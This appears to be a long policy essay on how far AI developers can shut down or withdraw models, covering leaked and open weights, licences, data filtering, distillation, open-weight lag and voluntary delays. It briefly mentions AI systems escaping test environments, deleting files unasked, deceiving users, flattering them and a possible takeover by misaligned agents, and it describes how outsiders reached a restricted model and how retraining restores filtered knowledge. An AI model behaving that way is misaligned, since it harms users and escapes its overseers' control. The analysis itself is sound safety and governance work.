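Employees can also push a developer to restrict its technology. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Researchers with rare skills were threatening to leave, the same threat that OpenAI's staff made five years later to keep their leader.

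At OpenAI, people who wanted more caution have mostly left a few at a time. Dario and Daniela Amodei left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, a precedent that Fortune (2023) recalled during the board crisis. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he resigned in protest after losing confidence in the company (Fortune, 2024). In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's case against OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional business. One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees (Fortune, 2025).

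None of these departures put as much pressure on the company as it faced in November 2023. The people leaving had no demand that nearly everyone shared, and no employer had offered to hire them all. Some also faced a financial threat that Altman's supporters didn't. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Each departure also weakens the next protest inside the company, because fewer cautious employees remain to join it.

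The founders of Anthropic gained the power to set stricter limits on their own models, including two limits they later refused to drop for the Pentagon. But they also created another leading developer, so anyone who wants to stop a whole class of models now has one more company to persuade.

### Boards built to withstand pressure

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to resist this kind of pressure. Investors could not vote its members out, and most members held no shares in the company. The board still lost, because its legal protection covered the directors' seats but not the staff, licence or computing power the company ran on.

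Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust protects the company's directors in a similar way. As the company described it in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic would choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. A very large majority of shareholders could still change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust makes it harder for investors to replace directors who order an expensive shutdown, but it doesn't stop engineers from resigning or give the trustees control over copies of Claude that other companies run.

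A board can prepare for a staff revolt in ways that a legal structure can't. It can decide beforehand which engineers would carry out a shutdown. It can also have independent experts test the model, so that employees see evidence on the first day, and promise that staff won't lose pay because a product has gone offline. A board would still be tempted to keep its plans secret, particularly if the chief executive opposed the decision. The directors of 2023 might have stayed as silent even with better plans.

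OpenAI now has a safety committee that can delay a model's release. According to Courthouse News, its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and the two boards otherwise have the same members. Delaying a release doesn't require taking anything away from customers, and staff can keep working on the model in the meantime.

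## Leaked and openly released weights

A developer whose model weights have reached the public can't list the people who hold a copy, let alone bargain with them. OpenAI's board, by contrast, knew in November 2023 that it was dealing with one partner and about 770 employees.

News reports tend to use the word "leak" for three different events. Outsiders may obtain weights that the developer meant to keep private, either by stealing them or by getting them from someone who had permission to hold them. They may use a model on someone else's servers without permission and without obtaining the weights. Or the developer may deliberately publish the weights and later regret it. Revoking access ends unauthorised use of a hosted model, but it doesn't stop people from running weights they have already copied, however they got them.

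### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the Mythos 5 model that it withdrew in June. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to about 50 organisations, for defensive work. Members of a private group on the chat service Discord began using it the same day.

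The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report of 21 April. A group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic names its other models, and someone working for one of Anthropic's contractors apparently helped. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group made the guess using information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks.

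Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group held the weights, so Anthropic could shut it out by changing the address, cancelling the contractor's credentials or cutting off the contractor altogether. But it could do this only once it knew about the group. Bloomberg's report came two weeks after the launch, and on 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group still had access. When VKTR covered the incident, Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had revoked the access.

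Revoking access also can't take back what people have already obtained from a model. If the group had saved a working exploit, it would have kept working until someone fixed the software it attacked.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. His claim that China must already have breached the model was a guess, but his point about the number of people with access is sound. It applies even more strongly to weights, because a careless holder can give everyone permanent access, while carelessness with a hosted model can expose it to a few strangers for a few weeks.

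### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers and officials who applied for them. By 3 March the weights had leaked, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). They spread through BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Within about ten days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

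Meta sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to websites that hosted copies of its model weights. A site that promptly removes material after a notice protects itself from liability. If the uploader objects, the site can put the material back after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant has gone to court. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) recounts that Meta gave up as copies multiplied and people began contesting the notices. To continue, Meta would have had to sue uploaders one by one and convince a judge that it owned a copyright in the weights.

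On 18 July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, with weights that anyone could download. The leak may well have influenced the decision, which would fit the sceptic's fourth premise, that developers give up restrictions they cannot enforce. But Meta had other reasons to publish. Unlike OpenAI, it did not depend on selling access to its models, and it stood to gain if outside programmers built on its technology.

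The French developer Mistral lost control of a model in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. People noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that Mistral sold access to only over a network. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2.

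Mistral did not fight the leak. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit the company, and users went on to convert Miqu into other formats and merge it into new models. He could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and Mistral was about to release a better one. If he had believed that Miqu could help someone build a weapon, he would have had few better options. Mistral could have sued its customer for breach of contract, but winning damages would not have removed any copies of the model.

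No one has shown that either leak involved a break-in. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in 2026. But a theft could go unreported, because an intelligence service would keep quiet about it and the victim might never notice.

In 2026 American developers complained publicly about a different kind of copying, called distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes their concern that foreign competitors are training cheaper models on American models' answers. Distillation can copy much of what a model does, but the copier never gets the weights. AI systems might one day cause a leak themselves. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported, after the disclosures of July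 2026, that some systems at the two companies had acted outside their test environments.

### Releases that developers tried to take back

Developers have also tried to withdraw models after they or a partner published the weights. Three cases show how much a withdrawal can remove.

| Model | What the developer withdrew | What stayed available, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway's copy on Hugging Face, in August 2024 | Copies under other accounts on Hugging Face, on other sites and on users' computers |
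| WizardLM-2 | Two models on Hugging Face, in April 2024 | Re-uploaded copies on Hugging Face, and commercial services that ran one of the models |
| Gemma | Access through Google's AI Studio website, in November 2025 | Google's programming interface, and the weights on public download sites |

Stable Diffusion is an image generator that university researchers in Munich developed with the company Runway, using computing power from another company, Stability AI. In October 2022, Runway published version 1.5 while Stability was holding it back to consider how to prevent misuse. Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property, and Runway replied that it had every right to publish. Hugging Face labelled the page as disputed but left it up, and Stability soon dropped the request. Stability could not delay the release on its own because Runway also had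 the right to release the model.

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 included links to images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 without explaining why. By then people had been building on the model for almost two years, and other users put it back on the site.

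A team of Microsoft researchers published two WizardLM-2 models on 15 April 2024 and removed them about a day later, explaining that they had forgotten a toxicity test that Microsoft required before any release. By then, other people had copied the models. Those people could lawfully keep and share their copies because the researchers had used the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permission irrevocably. Microsoft could do almost nothing about these copies. It could still withhold a third model, which the team had announced but not yet posted, and that model never appeared.

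Google removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Any visitor to AI Studio could type in a question, and Google said that it had never meant Gemma for consumers. It kept serving Gemma to programmers and left the weights online. This probably worked well as a restriction on consumers, since few people who want a quick factual answer will download a model to get it.

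### How much of a release can be undone

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, is a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this drawback.

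Once many people hold a model, its developer is very unlikely to get every copy deleted. Suppose *n* people hold it and each independently deletes it on request with probability *p*. The chance that no copy survives is *p* to the power *n*. If *p* is 99%, that chance is about 90% with ten holders, 37% with 100, and 0.004% with 1,000. Real holders are less cooperative than this, since some will keep a copy precisely because the developer wants it gone. A developer that discovers a leak while only a few people have the file should act at once, while it still has a reasonable chance of containing the leak.

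Withdrawing a model can do a lot of good even if some copies remain because, as Bengio and colleagues note, it deters casual users. In an invented example, a model has 10,000 users. 9,000 reach it through commercial services, 900 would download it only from its official page, and 100 already have a copy or would search for one. If the services and the official page both drop the model, it loses 99% of its users. That is enough if the model merely gives bad advice, but anyone planning to design a pathogen with it is likely to be among the remaining 100.

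The size of a model also affects who can keep using it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Interconnected. The smallest LLaMA model took up about 13 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of that. K3 is still easy to download and store, since it fits on a single two-terabyte drive and a home connection of 100 megabits a second can fetch it in about 35 hours.

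Running K3 is much harder, because the weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that do the calculations. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 12 of them for the weights alone. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so K3 would need two servers, which cost $48 an hour if each chip rents for $3 an hour. Few hobbyists would pay that for long, but a company or a well-funded criminal group easily could. Compressing the weights may reduce the cost, usually with some loss of quality.

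Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mostly a danger from well-resourced groups. They also note that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result for people who lack the skill to do this themselves. One such team is enough if the model runs on a laptop, but most users of a model of K3's size would still need a company willing to run the altered version for them.

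Models also lose their appeal with age. Almost nobody would choose the original LLaMA today, because newer open-weight models are better and just as easy to get. A developer that withdraws an ordinary model can therefore expect most people to switch to newer ones, even if they have a copy. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed in use longer than most models because many people had built their own versions of it and tools for it.

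How much less dangerous a leaked or openly released model becomes with age depends on whether the world changes around it. Programmers fix software flaws, so an old model that is good at finding them will gradually run out of easy targets. Nobody can issue a similar fix for the human body, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus in 2026 may be just as helpful in 2036.

### Why public licences are weak

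Once the weights are public, a developer that objects to how people use them has to rely mainly on the licence, and many licences give it nothing to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading models and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, which are common in open-source software and grant broad rights without conditions on what people use the model for. Of these models, 223 used Apache 2.0. Another 17.8% of the 500 had custom licences with use restrictions, and 3.4% were Gemma models, for which Google publishes a separate use policy.

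Even a licence with strict terms may be hard to enforce. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 reserves a right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that breaks its rules. That right formally covers every copy, but a downloaded file has no connection to the licensor, so nobody can exercise the right remotely.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that a developer has even the formal authority to restrict such a model, at least in the United States. A software licence usually gives permission to copy something the licensor owns. Someone who breaks the conditions loses that permission, and the owner can sue for copyright infringement. A licensor who doesn't own a copyright has no such permission to withdraw.

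Henderson and Lemley give two reasons why weights probably don't qualify for copyright. US copyright law protects only what a human author created, and although engineers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are close to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. No court had ruled on this when they wrote, so their conclusion is a well-argued prediction.

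A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose someone downloads a model, accepts a ban on military use, retrains the model and posts it under a new name without the ban. Anyone who then downloads the new version has promised the original developer nothing. Tse and colleagues report that original use restrictions often disappear when people upload modified models.

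Contract claims may also fail because federal copyright law overrides state contract law in some cases. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, a federal judge in California rejected the social network X's attempt to use its terms of service against a company collecting public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to create a private copyright system over material it didn't own. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building a competing model to be especially vulnerable to this argument. They think bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive it. For example, a rule against impersonating people protects privacy rather than controlling copying.

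No developer was known to have gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, even after clear evidence of misuse. This may be partly because many developers trained their models on text they had copied from websites without permission, sometimes against those websites' own terms. If a developer won a strong ruling on terms of use, website owners could later cite it against that developer.

Henderson and Lemley see a drawback in enforceable licence terms, which would also let companies block competition and discourage outside researchers from looking for flaws. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban those directly. Such a ban would have public authority behind it and bind everyone, including people who never saw a licence, but it still wouldn't let a developer recall a model.

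Licence terms can influence cautious companies even when it is doubtful that they can be enforced. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) acknowledges this doubt but predicts that businesses will probably comply to avoid legal risk. *Unlocking the Weights*, from the law firm Cooley, tells companies to check the licence first and to prepare for changes in a model's terms or availability. A law firm has an interest in making licences sound important, but a large company that follows such advice will hesitate to violate one, whatever a court might eventually decide.

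Websites that host models can also act on a licence without waiting for a court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023, and that its staff publicly cited the licence of the underlying project. Hugging Face was free to remove the models anyway, and the licence alone might not have forced it to do so if it had wanted to keep them up.

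### Commercial terms for large hosts

Kimi K3's licence mainly restricts companies that resell the model. Any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue that wants to offer K3 as a cloud service must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. According to Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds this threshold. Companies and researchers can still run K3 internally without paying.

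Moonshot presumably wanted mainly to earn money from a model that was expensive to train. It also needed help serving K3, because demand at launch was so high that it had to pause new sign-ups. A signed agreement also gives Moonshot more control over a host than a public licence would, because both sides have negotiated it and the host can't argue that it never agreed to the terms. The judge in the X case distinguished the website terms before him from a contract between two sophisticated companies. Moonshot could therefore include a duty to stop serving K3 on request and have a fair chance of enforcing it.

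A large host also has more to lose than an anonymous uploader. It has assets that a court can seize and customers who dislike legal uncertainty, and it will probably want Moonshot's next model. The host might be right that it needs nobody's permission to run K3, but acting on that view would risk a lawsuit and the loss of a useful supplier. Its switching cost *s*, as defined in the first section, is therefore high even if the copyright claim is doubtful.

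This makes a very large open-weight model easier to withdraw than a small one. Most K3 users need someone else's servers, and the companies with enough servers are the easiest for Moonshot to reach. A withdrawal order could remove most of the public's access, although it would not affect internal users, hosts below the revenue threshold or companies in countries where Moonshot could not realistically sue. The advantage will shrink as chips with more memory become common.

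Such agreements also give governments influence. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks it is unclear whether US courts would let the government ban the use of a freely downloaded model, because a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is much more clearly a business transaction, and the Commerce Department may have the power to block transactions it considers a threat to national security. By asking American hosts to sign contracts, Moonshot has given the US government a way to cut off K3's largest American hosts even if Moonshot wants them to continue.

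### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Licences and agreements work only if people obey them. A developer can avoid relying on this by making sure that the model never learns certain things, since every copy will then lack that knowledge too. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*.

The researchers filtered the training text in two steps. First, a simple program searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small AI classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classed as dangerous. Both steps together used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and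 removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the main training set.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One model was trained on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions. The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. The models trained on filtered text did poorly on these questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

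The researchers then simulated an attacker who has downloaded the weights and tries to restore the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous topics. They were more than ten times as resistant as the best alternatives the team tried.

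This is a large improvement, but it would not stop a determined expert. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the text the researchers originally used to train each model. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the whole attack would take roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single high-end chip could do that in less than a day. The attacker's main difficulty would be finding enough of the right text, and someone who already has a large library of specialist papers may not need much help from the model.

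The researchers also found that filtered models could use the missing dangerous information when it was included in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Another defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this problem. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. Detailed knowledge about enhancing viruses appears in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove it and still have a good general model. The ability to find security flaws is much harder to separate from the ability to write software, which is one of the main reasons people want these models. Filtering would also not have prevented the false accusation against Senator Blackburn, because a model can invent one without specialist knowledge.

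Developers have to choose what to filter before training begins, so filtering can't correct a fault they discover later. To find such faults while it can still withdraw the model, a developer can offer the model over a network before publishing the weights. Moonshot ran K3 only on its own platform from 16 July until it released the weights later that month. Z.AI was more cautious with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access over the network, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

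Even a few days of hosted access would have given Microsoft's researchers a chance to notice the missing toxicity test before anyone had a copy of WizardLM-2. But a waiting period protects the public only if the developer is willing to cancel the release. When Moonshot launched K3, it publicly promised to publish the weights, so it would have had to break that promise to withhold them.

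## Rival models as substitutes

A developer that holds the only copy of its model can switch it off, but it can't switch off its rivals' models. Hegseth relied on this when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Even a complete shutdown may therefore leave most of what the model could do available elsewhere.

### Stopping a model and removing an ability

How much rival models matter depends on why the developer wants to shut down or restrict its own. If the model misbehaves, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to touch, switching it off ends the problem, and a rival without the fault is a welcome replacement. If the developer wants to prevent people from misusing an ability, shutting down or restricting the model works only if they can't get that ability elsewhere.

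| Reason for withdrawing the model | Whether stopping this one model is enough |
|---|---|
| It deceives its users or ignores their instructions | Yes, unless the replacement has the same fault |
| It gives bad medical advice | Yes, if users move to a more accurate model |
| It helps attackers find flaws in software | Only until they can get another model that is as good at it |
| A government uses it to watch its own citizens | Only if no rival will supply that government |

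Withdrawing Fable 5 may have done little to remove the ability that worried the government in June. If Anthropic was right that its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the demonstrated exploit, anyone who wanted that exploit lost almost nothing, though Fable 5 could presumably do harder tasks that Haiku could not.

The best substitute also depends on the user. An ordinary business can move to another company's closed model the same day. An attacker who switches to another closed model has to get past the new company's safeguards and may lose the account. He may prefer a weaker open-weight model, because he can remove its safeguards and nobody can cut him off. The gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones is therefore the important figure for preventing misuse.

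### How far behind open-weight models are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

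"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times on resampled data and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the gap would have been six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5).

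Raschka (2026) gives the newest estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which counts the days that open-weight models take to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. By that count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with the closed models of early September, and Ergo with those of 9 June, the day Fable 5 went on sale.

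The lag tends to be longer in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February on narrow hacking tasks. On longer exercises, in which a model works its way through a simulated network, it matched only a model from the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from the six to ten that AISI had measured for older open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

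Open-weight models also trailed by about seven months on a visual and spatial reasoning test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. FutureSearch cites a CAISI evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind on less public tests. This fits Epoch AI's warning that open-weight developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public tests, which would make the usual estimates of the gap too low. The estimates also leave out the leading companies' unreleased closed models.

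Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open-weight models lag closed models by 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight models. The lag therefore means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). If both trends held, the gap would close in about 11 months, but Epoch AI's overall figure for the gap has grown, which is a reason to doubt that they will.

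The lag starts when the closed model first reaches a new level, not when its developer withdraws it. If open-weight models need *L* months to catch up and the developer withdraws its model *t* months after release, the withdrawal can keep the ability from users of open-weight models for at most *L* − *t* months. With a lag of six and a half months, a withdrawal after three days could keep it from them for more than six months, but a withdrawal after five months could do so for only six weeks, and attackers may already have used the model for what they needed.

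### Copying a model through its answers

Open-weight models may owe some of their progress to the closed models they are chasing. In distillation, a developer puts a great many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to answer in the same way. In the form that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to all the possible answers. If the teacher gives answer *i* the probability *pᵢ* and the student gives it *qᵢ*, training reduces

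−Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. A company selling a model over a network usually shows customers only the finished text. An outsider then has to train on the text alone and needs more questions to learn as much.

Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs can work very well when those outputs include the teacher's reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a student with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1 model. The student scored 72.6% on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error.

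A model distilled from another model's answers learns mainly what the questions cover. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley trained small models to imitate ChatGPT and found that human raters liked the results because the small models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style. On tasks that the training examples didn't cover, the small models had closed almost none of the gap with ChatGPT. Distillation also doesn't copy the separate programs that screen requests to the original model.

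In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month. The figures are Anthropic's own and don't measure how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which an honest customer could easily reach, and this suggests why distillation is hard to catch.

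A student model keeps working after its teacher is withdrawn, so distillation preserves some of the teacher's abilities. Which abilities survive depends on what the copier asked the teacher before the withdrawal. Someone who had collected a million answers about programming would keep a good programming assistant, but not the teacher's knowledge of medicine. The student may also keep the teacher's faults. If a developer withdraws a model for flattering its users, a student trained on the flattering answers will probably flatter its own users too.

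Withdrawing a closed model does stop rivals from collecting more of its outputs to train their own models. All the lag estimates come from a period when the leading closed models were mostly on sale and rivals could train on their outputs, so if a developer withdrew a model before anyone had distilled it, open-weight developers might need longer than four to seven months to match it. It would be hard to withdraw a model that early once it was on general sale, because Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

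### GPT-4o comes back

The sceptic's fourth premise is that developers soften a shutdown or decide against it because they expect it to fail. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o looks at first like an example. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner. Within about a day Altman said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

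None of these users had a copy of GPT-4o, so OpenAI could have kept it off. They could only complain or cancel their subscriptions, and OpenAI gave way because it wanted to keep its customers. It evidently hadn't foreseen their reaction when it ordered the shutdown. The episode supports the claim that a developer with full control of a model may still find a shutdown too unpopular to maintain, which is weaker than the sceptic's claim.

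Test scores are a limited measure of whether one model can substitute for another. Epoch AI gives the last main version of GPT-4o a score of 129.4, more than 20 points below GPT-5. Many users still didn't accept GPT-5 as a replacement, because they valued something the tests don't measure.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. But people had had six months to get used to newer models, and this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

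### Anthropic's six-week delay

A developer that believed restraint was useless would have little reason to slow down while its rivals kept going. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down, putting off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

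Anthropic postponed a model that didn't exist yet, which is much easier than withdrawing one that customers use. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay left Anthropic's current models on sale and that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects that included alignment.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long this would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The main assumption is that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the January run could start from better methods than a November run would have used. Lifland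 thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer than estimated.

The same group expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days each time it trains a model that advances the frontier.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
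|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effects are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that the company keeps to the rule throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. The 60-day figure also assumes that the waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

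### Whether holding back alone is futile

With rivals so close, a developer might conclude that restraint by one company is pointless, because it would lose customers and influence while someone else, perhaps less careful, developed the dangerous ability anyway. A report summarised by Fudan University makes this case against a pause by a single laboratory and proposes a joint, verified pause instead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone.

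Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI developers' choice of whether to slow down to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers get 80 each if both slow down and 50 each if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 30 and the other gets 90. Whatever the other does, each developer gets more by racing, so both race and get 50 instead of 80.

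This result depends on the payoff of 90 for racing alone. If racing alone is also dangerous for the racer, so that it gets only 70, each developer does best to slow down as long as it expects the other to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Such a disaster would also hurt the company responsible, which makes the real situation more like the case where racing alone pays 70. In that case, a developer needs good evidence that its rivals will hold back, and one company's restraint can help provide it.

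RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, puts the case against stopping alone in terms of probabilities. A company might think things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. By its own estimates, stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is right, but every company can believe it is the careful one. If they all reason this way, none of them stops, and at least some must be wrong about the 80%.

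Even a short delay can give defenders time to prepare. After a security breach in July, Altman said that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a similar warning from AISI that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time. If programmers fixed 10% of the remaining serious software flaws each month, they would fix about 47% in six months and 34% in four, but only about 1% in three days. On these figures, keeping a dangerous model from attackers for the whole lag would be well worth doing, but a delay like Anthropic's would hardly help defenders prepare.

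Defenders also need good models to find the flaws. A complete shutdown would take the model away from them while rivals kept catching up. Anthropic's decision in April to offer Mythos Preview only to selected organisations was probably more useful than withholding it from everyone, even though some unauthorised users gained access to it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that one company's restraint can also change what others do. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The estimate of two to three days leaves out any such effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads by example while also racing to build superintelligence, and so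 encourages its rivals to do both.

Lifland wants to go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement to slow down. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without letting China win. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland's plan depends on other countries believing that the pause is real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions. Amodei has promised independent evaluators much the same access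 as employees, which could help settle such doubts.

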